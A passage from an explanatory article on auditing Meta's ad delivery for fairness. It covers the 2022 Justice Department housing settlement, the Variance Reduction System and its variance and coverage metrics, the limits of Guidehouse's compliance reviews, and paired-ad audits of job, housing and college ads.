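# Auditing ad platforms' fairness commitments with test advertisements

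## How ads are delivered and what Meta promised to change

Online advertising platforms make money by showing ads to particular people, and the platform makes the final decision about who sees each ad. Meta, the company that runs Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, is the best-documented case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) against the company, Meta earned about $114.9 billion from advertising in 2021. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) reports that around 2019, outside researchers began to find that its system could steer ads towards certain groups even when the advertiser had chosen an extremely broad audience. This skew matters most for ads about homes, jobs and loans. The Fair Housing Act, a federal civil rights law, forbids discrimination by race, sex and several other traits in housing, including in housing ads. In 2022 Meta settled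 a federal lawsuit under that Act by promising to limit the skew in its housing ads.

An outsider can test a promise of this kind by opening an ordinary advertiser's account, paying to run test ads on the platform and measuring who receives them. Researchers call this a black-box audit because it uses only the tools and data available to any advertiser, not the company's internal data. To design one, the auditor needs to know something about how the platform picks an ad's viewers and exactly what the company promised.

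### Targeting and delivery

An ad reaches its viewers in two steps, targeting and delivery. In targeting, the advertiser picks a goal (such as visits to a website), uploads the text and image, sets a budget, and describes the audience by characteristics such as place, age and interests. In delivery, Meta chooses which of the people who fit that description see the ad, and how often. Meta has to choose because a modest budget pays to reach only part of a large audience.

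Ad delivery is measured in impressions, the number of times the ad was shown, and reach, the number of different accounts that saw it. An ad shown ten times to one account has ten impressions and a reach of one.

Meta has substantially restricted how advertisers can target housing, employment and credit ads. Advertisers in the United States cannot target these ads by age, gender or ZIP code, and any location they choose must cover a radius of at least 15 miles. These limits came out of a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance. They don't restrict how Meta chooses who sees an ad within the advertiser's target audience.

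### The auction

Each time someone scrolling through Facebook or Instagram comes to a slot for an ad, Meta gathers the ads whose audiences include that person and runs an automatic auction among them. The ad with the highest total value takes the slot:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is a machine-learning model's prediction of how likely this person is to take that action, based on the person's behavior on and off Facebook, the content of the ad and the time of day. Another model computes the quality score from signs such as sensational wording or viewers hiding the ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, stress that Meta's models control every number in the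 formula and that the advertiser sees none of these numbers. Meta usually sets even the bid, since most advertisers give it a budget and let it bid for each viewer.

An ad can reach a skewed audience even when its targeting is neutral. Suppose a landlord advertises an apartment to everyone within 15 miles, bidding $2 per click, and the quality score adds 0.01. The model predicts a 3% chance of a click from one person and a 1% chance from another. The ad is worth 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07 in the first person's auction and 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 in the second's. If the strongest rival ad is worth 0.05 in both, only the first person sees the landlord's ad. If the model's predictions run somewhat higher for men than for women, the ad will go mostly to men, even though the landlord did not target by sex and the formula does not include it.

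Delivery can also be uneven when the predictions are identical for men and women. Suppose the apartment ad is worth 0.05 in every auction, but other advertisers compete harder for women, so the best rival ad is worth 0.06 in a woman's auction and 0.04 in a man's. The apartment ad then wins only the man's slot. Meta lists competition among advertisers as a possible cause of uneven delivery, along with differences in people's interests and in how they use the platform.

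Removing sex and race from the models' inputs is a weak remedy for skewed delivery, because the remaining data correlates with both. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Facebook employees acknowledged in 2018 that even without those inputs, the algorithm would still skew delivery by sex and race.

### The 2022 settlement

The case began in August 2018, when an official of the Department of Housing and Urban Development filed an administrative complaint. On June 21, 2022, the Justice Department filed both a lawsuit and a settlement in federal court in New York. The Justice Department alleged that Facebook had let advertisers include or exclude people by protected traits, and that its delivery algorithms relied partly on such traits to decide who received housing ads. It also objected to a tool then called Lookalike Audience, which finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing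 customers.

Meta denied wrongdoing, and the settlement contains no finding of liability. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act but a trivial sum for a business of its size. The changes to the ad system in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) mattered more.

In its 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta agreed to stop delivering housing ads through a tool called Special Ad Audience by December 31, 2022. Meta had introduced the tool after the 2019 settlement to replace Lookalike Audience for housing, employment and credit ads. Special Ad Audience ignored age, gender and ZIP code but behaved much like Lookalike Audience. In tests that the Justice Department cited, an ad based on an all-male customer list reached an audience that was 99% male with Lookalike Audience and more than 95% male with Special Ad Audience.

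Meta also had to develop a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to reduce the differences in sex and in estimated race or ethnicity between the people who could see a housing ad and the people who did see it. (Housing ads here include ads for mortgages, homeowner's insurance and home appraisals.) The June 2022 agreement set no targets for the system. It gave the two sides until December to agree on them, or the whole settlement would lapse. They did agree, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the targets in a letter to the court on January 9, 2023. Meta switched on VRS for US housing ads the same day. The targets were to bind Meta, under court oversight, until June 2026.

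In October 2023, Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights, reported in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that VRS now also covered US employment and credit ads, and that housing and employment ads in Canada would follow by the end of the month. The settlement did not require either expansion.

### The four measures

Meta's promise depends on four quantities that an auditor has to get right. The first two describe who could have seen an ad and who did.

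An ad's eligible audience consists of the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and who received at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the last thirty days. Each user counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw in that time. For a group g, such as women:

eligible ratio(g) = ad impressions of all kinds that eligible users in g received in 30 days ÷ ad impressions of all kinds that all eligible users received in 30 days

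Because the eligible ratio is weighted by impressions, a group that spends more time on the platform is expected to receive more of every ad, and a gap that comes purely from time spent does not count as skew. For example, if an eligible audience has 100 men who each saw 300 ads in the month and 100 women who each saw 200, the men account for 30,000 of 50,000 impressions. The eligible ratio is then 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women, although there are as many women as men.

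The delivery ratio concerns the one ad under examination:

delivery ratio(g) = impressions of this ad that went to g ÷ all impressions of this ad

For sex, Meta uses what users state in their profiles and excludes impressions shown to people whose sex is unknown. It has no record of race, so it estimates race from surname and place of residence using a method called BISG.

Variance is the distance between the two distributions:

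variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio(g) − delivery ratio(g)|

Variance here means the smallest share of impressions that would have to be reassigned between groups to make the delivery ratio match the eligible ratio. It is unrelated to variance in statistics. The court papers call it Earth Mover's Distance, and Meta's engineers call it shuffle distance. Imana and colleagues give an example in which the eligible ratio is (0.5, 0.5) for men and women and the delivery ratio is (0.4, 0.6). The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, 400 went to men and 600 to women, and moving 100 of them from women to men would close the gap. The formula halves the sum because each impression moved narrows both gaps at once.

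Meta computes variance separately for sex (male and female) and for estimated race or ethnicity (African American, Hispanic, White and Other). In the example, a variance of 10% meant that women received one and a half times as many impressions as men. The same variance can mean a larger relative shortfall for a small group. For instance, an ad's eligible audience might be 55% White, 20% Hispanic, 15% African American and 10% Other, while its impressions go 65% to White users, 20% to Hispanic users, 5% to African American users and 10% to Other users. The variance is also 10%, but African American users received a third of their expected share.

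Coverage turns the scores of single ads into a score for the platform:

coverage = housing ads with variance at or below the threshold ÷ all housing ads that count

The letter of January 2023 fixed two thresholds, 10% and 5%, and raised the required coverage in three stages during that year. For sex at the 10% threshold, among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the requirement went from 82.6% in April to 87.2% in August and 91.7% in December. The December figures then held for the rest of the term:

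| Variance no higher than | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The bottom row sets the loosest requirement. More than four in ten ads with at least 300 impressions could miss the 5% mark for race without any breach. Coverage also counts every ad equally, so an ad with a million impressions counts the same as one with 1,001.

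### How VRS changes who sees an ad

VRS starts when an ad is labeled as concerning housing, employment or credit. Advertisers must declare such ads, and Meta separately looks for unlabeled ads that should have the label. For the first k impressions, where k is a small fixed number, Meta logs who sees the ad without adjusting its delivery. It then counts those viewers by sex and estimated race, adds random noise to the counts to protect individuals' privacy, and compares the result with an estimate of the eligible ratio. After that, VRS can adjust the ad's standing in every auction, and Meta repeats the measurement after every further k impressions.

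Meta gives the example of an ad for a fundraising internship, aimed at people interested in charities. Men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions. If the first measurements show more of the ad's impressions going to men, VRS changes its adjustments to bring the split back towards even.

The system has to do this without knowing any viewer's sex or race. The Meta engineers who built it, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), explain how in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. For each possible viewer, the model receives a numerical summary of that person's past activity, which excludes protected traits, and the direction of the ad's current gap. For sex, that direction is a plus or minus sign indicating whether women have so far received too many impressions or too few. By training in a simulated auction, the model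 learns which kinds of viewers tend to narrow which kinds of gaps. Meta acknowledges that the summaries probably correlate with demographics, and without that correlation the method would hardly work.

Sex and race each have their own model, and each model's output counts as one vote. When the two disagree, VRS makes no upward adjustment. The outcome enters the auction as one more factor:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate × VRS multiplier + ad quality score

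A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, a higher one improves the ad's chances with this viewer, and a lower one worsens them. In the apartment example, the ad was worth 0.03 to the second person and lost to a rival worth 0.05. A multiplier of 2.5 raises it to 2 × 0.01 × 2.5 + 0.01 = 0.06, so the second person sees the apartment ad. Timmaraju and colleagues took fixed values from past auctions instead of tailoring the multiplier to each auction. The upward value puts a housing ad at the top about 40% of the time, and the downward value sends it to the bottom about 85% of the time. The advertiser does not learn the multiplier or its effect on the campaign's cost.

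Meta tested the system on live traffic for two weeks and compared the share of ads that exceeded 10% variance with the share in a control group. With upward adjustments alone, that share fell by 54% for sex and 30% for race. With adjustments in both directions, it fell by 76% for sex and 54% for race. Race was harder to balance than sex in both versions, which fits the lower targets for race in the settlement.

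Some variance will remain however good the model is, because Meta cannot foresee who will log on during a campaign and the aims for sex and race sometimes conflict. Variance is especially hard to reduce for small ads, because VRS learns from its rounds and small ads have few of them. In Meta's example, k is 15, so an ad with 15,000 impressions gives the system 1,000 rounds to correct itself, while an ad with 150 gives it ten. This is probably why the targets start at 300 impressions and are stricter for ads above 1,000.

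The system acts to reduce a gap in the same way whether the prediction model, rival bids or chance caused it.

### What makes the promise checkable

An auditor can check a fairness commitment only if it specifies a metric, a threshold, a population of ads and a period. Without a threshold, any improvement, however slight, would fulfill a promise of more equitable delivery. The June 2022 settlement had roughly this problem, because it described what Meta would compare but not how close the match had to be. The January 2023 letter supplied the missing parts. The completed commitment uses variance as the metric, sets limits of 10% and 5% with a required coverage for each, and applies to housing ads with at least 300 impressions in the United States, over four-month reporting periods.

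The detailed rules for any of these can change the answer. Guidehouse, the firm that checks Meta's compliance figures, describes one such rule in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). During 2023, an ad counted only if it began and ended within the same four-month period. From 2024, an ad counts in the period in which it ends, even if it began in an earlier one.

The targets apply to housing ads as a whole, and even the strictest allows 8.3% of ads to exceed its limit by any amount. A single badly skewed test ad therefore doesn't breach them. It may be evidence that VRS is working poorly, but an auditor needs many ads to conclude that.

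Meta voluntarily extended the same kind of system to employment and credit ads, but the settlement sets no coverage target for them. Imana and colleagues urge Meta to publish the targets it applies. An auditor can still measure how far such an ad's delivery departs from its audience and compare the result with that of a housing ad, but can't find Meta in breach because Meta has not committed to a figure for these ads.

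Even the housing promise, which is fully specified, is difficult for outside auditors to check. Only Meta has the thirty-day impression counts used to calculate the eligible ratio, so auditors have to estimate the baseline for measuring variance.

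## What a review of reported figures can and cannot show

Under the settlement, Meta writes a compliance report on its housing ads every four months, and Guidehouse, an outside firm, reviews it. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. According to the Justice Department, the agreement requires Meta to make available any information needed to verify compliance, and the court settles disputes over what that includes.

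Guidehouse's three reports on the year from September 2023 to August 2024 all conclude that Meta met its targets. A reader could take that conclusion to mean any of four things:

- **The arithmetic is right.** Meta's coverage percentages follow from the impression counts it reported.
- **The calculation code works.** Meta's software turns records of users and ads into correct counts.
- **The reported impressions are true.** The counts match what people on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger were actually shown.
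- **People's access improved.** More people in under-served groups now see housing ads.

Guidehouse's work settles whether the arithmetic is correct and gives good evidence about the code, but almost none about access or whether the impression counts are accurate.

### Recomputing variance and coverage

Meta gives Guidehouse one row of data for every housing ad with at least 300 impressions. Each row contains a scrambled ad number, the start and end dates, a size class (300 to 1,000 impressions, or more than 1,000) and twelve impression counts. Six of the counts describe the eligible audience: men, women, White, Hispanic, African American and Other. The remaining six give the ad's own impressions for the same groups. Meta also enters the variance it calculated for sex and for race.

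Guidehouse converts the counts into shares and applies the settlement's formula. Suppose a row lists 600 eligible impressions for men and 400 for women, and the ad had 1,080 impressions among men and 920 among women. The eligible ratio is 60% to 40%, the delivery ratio is 54% to 46%, and the variance is 6%. The ad meets the 10% threshold but not the 5% threshold. Guidehouse does this for every ad and then calculates the percentage that meet each threshold.

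For ads with at least 300 impressions, the results were as follows:

| Variance no higher than | Target | Sept–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

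Meta also met every target for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. In the latest period, its coverage for race at the 10% threshold was 85.5% for these ads, against a target of 81.0%. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's to one decimal place in every cell.

The last column comes from the report of October 30, 2024, which Guidehouse updated that December. The Justice Department's web page for the case, last updated in January 2025, lists no later report. Five more full reporting periods ended before the commitment expired in June 2026.

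The difference of 0.0 is expected, because two parties who apply the same formula to the same twelve numbers should agree unless one of them makes a mistake. The match rules out mistakes in the final stage, such as a miscounted list of ads or a wrongly applied threshold, but it can't reveal a mistake in the twelve numbers.

### Running invented users through Meta's process

To look further back, Guidehouse would need data on individual users and impressions, which it reports is not available, so it used synthetic data instead. For the October 2024 report, it created 10 million synthetic users, each with a surname, a home area and a sex, and 10,000 synthetic housing ads that ran for ten days. It took surnames and areas from census data and modeled the spread of variance on the figures Meta had reported for the previous period. Because Guidehouse had created the dataset, it could calculate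 the correct results and compare them with Meta's.

Meta then ran the synthetic data through the process it uses for real ads. That process first samples up to 6,000 users from each ad's eligible audience, because Meta does not store the full audience. It then estimates race using BISG, adds random noise to the group totals to protect privacy, and finally adds up the impressions and computes variance and coverage. Meta ran the sampling and race estimation 30 times each, and Guidehouse compared the output with its own calculations.

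Four of the six observations in the October 2024 report come from this exercise. One is that Meta's sampling behaves like random sampling. Women made up 56.66% of both the synthetic audience and Meta's samples, and the racial shares matched almost as closely.

A sample can give a slightly different coverage figure from the whole audience. At the 5% threshold, coverage for sex was 79.43% in the full synthetic audience and 78.85% on average in Meta's samples. For race, the figures were 53.48% and 52.87%. Both errors made Meta look slightly worse. At the 10% threshold, the differences were 0.05 percentage points or less.

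Guidehouse considers Meta's samples large enough, partly because a standard rule requires only 385 users to estimate a share to within 5 percentage points. That rule is too loose for this purpose, because a 5-point error in the eligible ratio for men and women can change an ad's variance by 5 points, the entire stricter threshold. Meta's usual sample of 6,000 is much safer, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

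The observation on privacy noise matters most for checking a single ad. Guidehouse looked at how much each synthetic ad's variance for race changed across Meta's 30 runs, which all used the same underlying impressions. The steadiest ad's variance stayed between 8.25% and 8.29%. The least steady ad's ranged from 3.12% to 14.07%, so that ad passed both thresholds in one run and failed both in another.

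Across thousands of ads, these swings mostly cancel out. Coverage for race at the 10% threshold stayed between 78.35% and 78.84% in all 30 runs, compared with 78.05% without noise. Here the noise helped Meta by about half a point. Meta had argued that noise should usually do the opposite, since it tends to raise variance and so lower coverage. Guidehouse identified two exceptions:

- Many ads may sit just above a threshold, where noise can push some of them under it.
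- Many ads may have very few impressions in some group. Meta resets any count that the noise turns negative to zero, and this can reduce the measured variance.

In the real data for May to August 2024, more ads were just below each threshold than just above it, so the first exception did not apply. Guidehouse judged the resetting reasonable and in line with the literature, but it did not estimate how much the resetting added to Meta's real coverage.

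BISG gives each person a probability of belonging to each racial group, and Meta assigns a person to a group only when that probability exceeds 50%. Guidehouse tried 60%, the top of the range it describes as best practice. In its own calculations on synthetic data without noise, coverage fell from 53.5% to 52.2% at the 5% variance threshold and rose from 78.1% to 80.5% at the 10% threshold. A reasonable change in the cutoff can therefore move the race figures by one to two and a half points. Meta's margin for race at the 10% threshold was 1.2 points in late 2023 and 3.7 points by mid-2024, so the later pass is much more secure.

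This exercise also exposed a fault in Meta's sampling software. While following up the synthetic results for the Guidehouse report of March 2024, Meta discovered that the software often returned too few users. Between November 24 and December 31, 2023, only 73.2% of samples were complete, and about one in ten had less than three quarters of the users Meta had requested. Meta replaced the software in January 2024.

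Imana and colleagues write that the reviewer "simply computes" variance and coverage from the totals Meta provides. This describes the recomputation accurately but omits the synthetic-data tests. Guidehouse has assessed Meta's calculation process as a separate step since its first report, in 2023.

The tests still have two limits. First, Meta ran them, so Guidehouse relies on Meta's word that they used the same software and settings as real ads. For the March 2024 report, the test used samples of 5,000 users while the live system was requesting 6,000. The mismatch did no harm because the live samples were larger, but it was discovered only when Meta looked into the results. Second, the synthetic data starts out complete, with a correct record of who saw each ad, so the tests don't check how Meta makes that record from live traffic.

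### Assuming the worst about doubtful ads

The last two observations in the October 2024 report come from the real data. One is left over from the sampling fault. Almost all ads now had large enough samples, but about 0.01% had an incomplete sample of 385 users or fewer on at least one day. Guidehouse couldn't redraw those samples, so it recalculated coverage with all of these ads counted as failures. Coverage fell by 0.1 points for race at the 10% threshold, among ads with at least 300 impressions, and did not change anywhere else.

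Meta also leaves some impressions out of its figures. The figures for sex exclude people of unknown sex, and the figures for race exclude people whose home area Meta cannot estimate or has fewer than 100 adults. Meta reports no race figures when an ad's audience has fewer than ten people. As a result, an ad's total impressions can differ between the sex columns and the race columns. For 1.67% of ads, the two totals for delivered impressions differed by more than 20%.

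Guidehouse again assumed the worst and counted every ad with a gap of that size as a failure. With both adjustments, coverage for race at the 10% threshold fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%. This is a sound way to handle missing information, because coverage would meet the target even if every doubtful ad had been badly skewed, but it works only for ads that Guidehouse knows to be doubtful.

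The Guidehouse report of June 2024 describes another kind of omission. Meta had left some housing ads that advertisers had also labeled as employment or credit ads out of its coverage figures, even though VRS had processed them. Meta still passed after Guidehouse added these ads back.

### Whether the reported impressions are true

Suppose an ad's eligible audience is evenly split and Meta shows the ad 700 times to men and 300 times to women. The correct variance is 20%. If a logging error turns those counts into 540 and 460, the row will show a variance of 4%. Guidehouse will also calculate 4%, record a difference of 0.0 and count the ad as a success. The synthetic tests will not catch the error either, because it happened before the calculation.

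Guidehouse's procedure would produce the same result if Meta had misreported its impressions, though there is no evidence that it has, by accident or otherwise. Imana and colleagues also note that the reviewer has no privileged access to Meta's internal data and runs no test ads, so it can do little to check the impressions or their breakdown by group. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the nonprofit Upturn based on the same research, concludes that outsiders cannot fully audit VRS because Meta does not release enough data.

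The list of ads raises a similar problem. Coverage is a percentage of housing ads, so it depends on Meta recognizing which ads are housing ads. An apartment ad that Meta fails to label gets no adjustment from VRS and never enters the file. The settlement separately requires Meta to check a sample of ads every four months and report how many it wrongly labeled as housing ads and how many housing ads it missed, but those figures also come from Meta.

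The settlement entitles Guidehouse to whatever information it needs, so a deeper review would not have required new powers. A reviewer could, for example, ask to trace a random sample of real ads from the server logs to the final row. Meta's privacy measures would complicate this because the company does not keep estimates of individual users' race.

### How a true, passing figure can mean little

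Even if every count is correct, a passing score does not show that more people are seeing housing ads. One reason is that the settlement measures impressions instead of people. In an extreme example from Imana and colleagues, Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible ratio is even, the variance is zero, because each sex received 100 impressions. Applying the same formula to the people reached gives a variance of 49% if the audience has equal numbers of men and women.

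Less extreme cases have the same problem. If 400 men see an ad an average of 1.25 times and 250 women see it twice, each sex has 500 impressions and the variance is again zero, though 60% more men than women saw the ad. VRS uses impression counts, so showing the ad again to a woman who has already seen it closes the gap as much as showing it to a woman who hasn't.

Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by reach, the number of different people shown an ad. Showing an ad 100 times to one woman is no substitute for showing it once to each of 100 women. There is still a case for counting impressions, because Meta's auction allocates them one at a time, which makes them what VRS can most directly control, and a second showing may help someone who scrolled past the first. Guidehouse could not measure variance by reach with its present data, because Meta's rows do not include it.

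Separate scores for sex and race can also hide a disparity affecting people of a particular sex and race, such as Black women. Ebadolahi notes that VRS does not address discrimination based on a combination of traits. Suppose an ad's eligible impressions are split evenly among Black women, Black men, White women and White men, but its actual impressions are split evenly between Black men and White women. Men and women each receive half the impressions, as do Black and White users, so both variances are zero even though no Black woman sees the ad. Meta's rows give totals by sex and by race but not for the two combined, so Guidehouse couldn't detect this either.

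Another weakness of coverage is that it counts every ad equally. At the 10% threshold, the target for race among ads above 1,000 impressions is 81%, so 19% of those ads may miss the threshold. Imana and colleagues asked how much that allowance could matter if the 19% were the largest ads. There is no public record of impressions for housing ads, so they used nearly 33,000 political ads that ran in the United States in 2024 and had at least 300 impressions each. Together these ads had about 1.3 billion impressions, most of them from a small number of large campaigns.

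They compared leaving out the largest ads with leaving out the same number at random:

| Ads allowed to miss the limit | Share of impressions if chosen at random | Share of impressions if they are the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (race, 10% threshold) | 19% | 78.9% |
| 39% (race, 5% threshold) | 39% | 90.3% |

Meta could therefore report 81% coverage while nearly four fifths of all impressions came from ads with no limit on their skew.

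This calculation shows what the targets allow, not what Meta does. It assumes that spending on housing ads is about as concentrated as spending on political ads, which Imana and colleagues think is consistent with data Meta has published. Switching VRS off for large advertisers would contradict the Justice Department's description of a system that operates on all housing ads. There is also reason to doubt that the largest ads are the ones that fail, because VRS has more chances to correct a large ad, and Meta's coverage is higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300. The coverage comparison is inconclusive, though, because it puts ads with 2,000 impressions and ads with 2 million in the same class.

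Guidehouse could settle most of this without new data. Each row already contains the ad's impressions and variance, so the firm could publish the percentage of impressions, as well as the percentage of ads, that fell within each threshold. Imana and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis and also want separate coverage targets for small and large advertisers.

Finally, coverage doesn't show whether anyone is better off than before. Some ads would stay within 10% variance even without VRS, and the compliance figures include no comparison group of ads run without it. The targets also set no minimum for total delivery, so Meta can close a gap by showing an ad less to the better-served group without showing it more to anyone else.

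### The questions left for an outside measurement

An outsider with an advertiser's account cannot recompute coverage, which depends on every housing ad in the country. But an outsider can choose the audience, pay for the ad and see how many people it reached and what it cost. This makes it possible to investigate several questions that Guidehouse's procedure leaves open:

- Does an ad that VRS adjusts reach a more balanced audience than an identical ad that it leaves alone? Guidehouse has no unadjusted ads for comparison.
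- How many different people in each group see the ad, and how often? Meta reports only impressions to Guidehouse.
- What does the adjustment cost the advertiser, and does a fixed budget now reach fewer people? Guidehouse receives no information on costs.
- Does Meta treat an ad with a large budget in the same way as one with a small budget? Answering this would be expensive, since the auditor would have to pay for the large ads.
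- Does VRS work as well for employment and credit ads as for housing ads? The compliance reports do not cover them.

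## Designing the comparison so that a difference comes from the platform

Suppose an auditor runs one job ad, aims it at equal numbers of men and women, and finds that 60% of the people who saw it were men. The platform's models may have predicted that men were more likely to click, more men may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have bid more to reach women. The auditor can't distinguish these explanations with one ad, so they need a second ad to compare it with.

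### How competition skews a neutral ad

The skew that rival bids caused in the apartment example also occurs with real ads. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, tested an ad promoting careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They designed the ad to be gender neutral and ran it in 191 countries, yet men saw it 20% more often than women. They attribute this to many advertisers wanting to reach younger women, which makes women more expensive to reach. A system that buys the cheapest views therefore shows the ad to men more often.

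The price gap between men and women can be small. On Facebook, a click cost about 12 cents for either sex, and women's clicks cost only a tiny fraction of a cent more, according to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*. However, women who saw the ad clicked on it more often, so each impression among women cost more. On Twitter, $31 bought about 52,000 impressions among men and $46 bought about 66,000 among women, or roughly 60 and 70 cents per thousand, according to Scientific American figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021). The researchers ruled out several other causes, including that women use social media less, according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, a Canadian business research center.

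In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested whether an ad's budget affects the gender mix of its audience on Facebook. They ran the same ad to the same target audience at six daily budgets between $1 and $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw it at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. The likely reason is that a low-budget ad loses the more expensive auctions, and more of those are to reach women.

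Whether the cause of a gap in ad delivery matters depends on the promise being tested. Under Meta's settlement, a gap counts whatever its cause. But to show that the platform's own predictions steer ads by sex or race, an auditor has to remove the effects of time online and rival bids from the result.

A balanced audience doesn't show that the platform is neutral. Suppose competing advertisers bid so much more to reach women that an ad the platform treats neutrally gets an audience that is 40% women. A nursing ad whose audience is 50% women would look fair on its own, even though the platform has steered it towards women.

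### Two different ads for the same audience

Ali and colleagues solved this problem with paired ads, running two or more at the same time, to the same audience, with the same budget and bidding strategy, and changing only the content. The same people were online for both ads, and both competed with the same rival advertisers. If Facebook ignored the content, the two ads would reach about the same mix of people, whether that mix was 40% or 60% women. The auditor therefore measures the gap between the ads rather than how far each one is from an even split.

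In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) call paired ads the only known way for a black-box audit to isolate the algorithm's role.

The first pair of ads promoted bodybuilding and cosmetics. On average, more than 75% of the bodybuilding ad's viewers were men and more than 90% of the cosmetics ad's viewers were women. Ali and colleagues then removed the text, headline and image and put them back one at a time. The image made by far the largest difference. Even with all three removed, men made up 48% of the audience for the ad that linked to bodybuilding.com and 40% for the one that linked to elle.com, so the link is also part of an ad's content.

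Ali and colleagues tested whether viewers had caused the skew, for example because men clicked on the bodybuilding ad early on and Facebook then showed it to more men. They made stereotypically masculine and feminine images 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while the file still contained the picture. Among all US adults, the audience was about 58% men for ads with the invisible masculine images and about 44% men for ads with the invisible feminine ones. Viewers could not have told the ads apart, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the images itself.

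The researchers then ran ads for eleven kinds of job, with five images for each, that linked to real job listings. They targeted all the ads at the same audience for 24 hours. The people who saw the lumber ads were 72% white and 90% male in the most extreme case, while those who saw the supermarket cashier ads were 85% women and those who saw the taxi ads were 75% Black.

The housing ads show why a comparison ad is necessary. Ali and colleagues advertised cheap and luxury homes, for rent and for sale, alongside a generic ad that linked to Google. They estimated viewers' race from location. The audience for a luxury rental ad was about 73% Black, similar to the generic ad's audience. The ad for cheap houses to buy differed from the generic ad, with an audience that was 51% Black. Without the generic ad, the luxury rental ad would have looked heavily skewed and the ad for cheap houses almost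 perfectly balanced.

Paired ads with different content can show that the platform responds to content, but not that the response is unjustified. If men are more interested in bodybuilding, showing them more bodybuilding ads may be what everyone wants. For job ads, a platform could defend a skew by saying that it was finding qualified people. Ali and colleagues don't claim that every skew is wrong, and they caution that their lumberjack ads may not represent all lumberjack ads.

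### Similar jobs at different employers

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination in job advertising but lets employers favor people who meet a genuine requirement of the job. A difference in qualifications can therefore be a serious defense for uneven ad delivery. To rule out this defense, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, paired ads for jobs that required similar qualifications, at employers whose workforces had different proportions of men and women. Qualifications then could not explain a gap in delivery between the two ads.

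They used three pairs:

| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers male) | Instacart (more than 50% of drivers female) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees female) | Netflix (35% of technical staff female) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% female in car dealerships generally) | Reeds Jewelers (62% female in jewelry stores generally) |

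Each pair of ads ran on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with three separate audiences per platform. The text and images were neutral, and each ad had a budget of $50. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant gender gap in the same direction as the gap in the existing workforce. For example, the Domino's ad went to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad.

On LinkedIn, eight of the nine tests showed no significant gap. The ninth, for the sales jobs, was barely significant. That is weak evidence of skew, because nine tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm more than a third of the time.

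The results support the conclusion that any skew in ad delivery was much smaller on LinkedIn than on Facebook for the same ads, but they don't prove that LinkedIn's delivery was neutral. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from location, which was missing for 31% to 44% of impressions in the runs they describe in detail. In one of the delivery-driver runs, women received 49% of the usable Domino's impressions and 54% of the usable Instacart impressions. This gap is in the expected direction, but with fewer than 500 usable impressions per ad, it could easily be chance.

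Matching qualifications doesn't control for differences in interest. Men may have clicked on Domino's ads more often than women in the past, and Facebook's predictions may have reflected that. Korolova told The Intercept (2021) that this was possible, but argued that when an advertiser asks for a broad audience and gets a skewed one, Facebook may be putting its own long-term business interests first. This is a good argument about who is responsible, but neither it nor the information in an advertiser's account can show which data produced the predictions.

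### Colleges with different histories

The same method works outside employment if the auditor can find two similar offers with different histories. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) paired for-profit and public colleges in the United States. For-profit colleges have a record of aiming recruitment at racial minorities, and Black students make up 25% of their enrollment, compared with 14% at public colleges. The researchers expected a delivery system trained on past behavior to repeat this pattern.

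The audit used colleges that admitted about half or more of their applicants, offered part-time online degrees and already advertised on Meta. This reduced the effects of academic record and distance. The colleges that differed most in their share of Black students were Strayer University, at 79%, and Colorado State University, at 7%. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the audit ran each pair of ads on Meta for 24 hours, with a budget of $50 per ad, to audiences with equal numbers of Black and white people.

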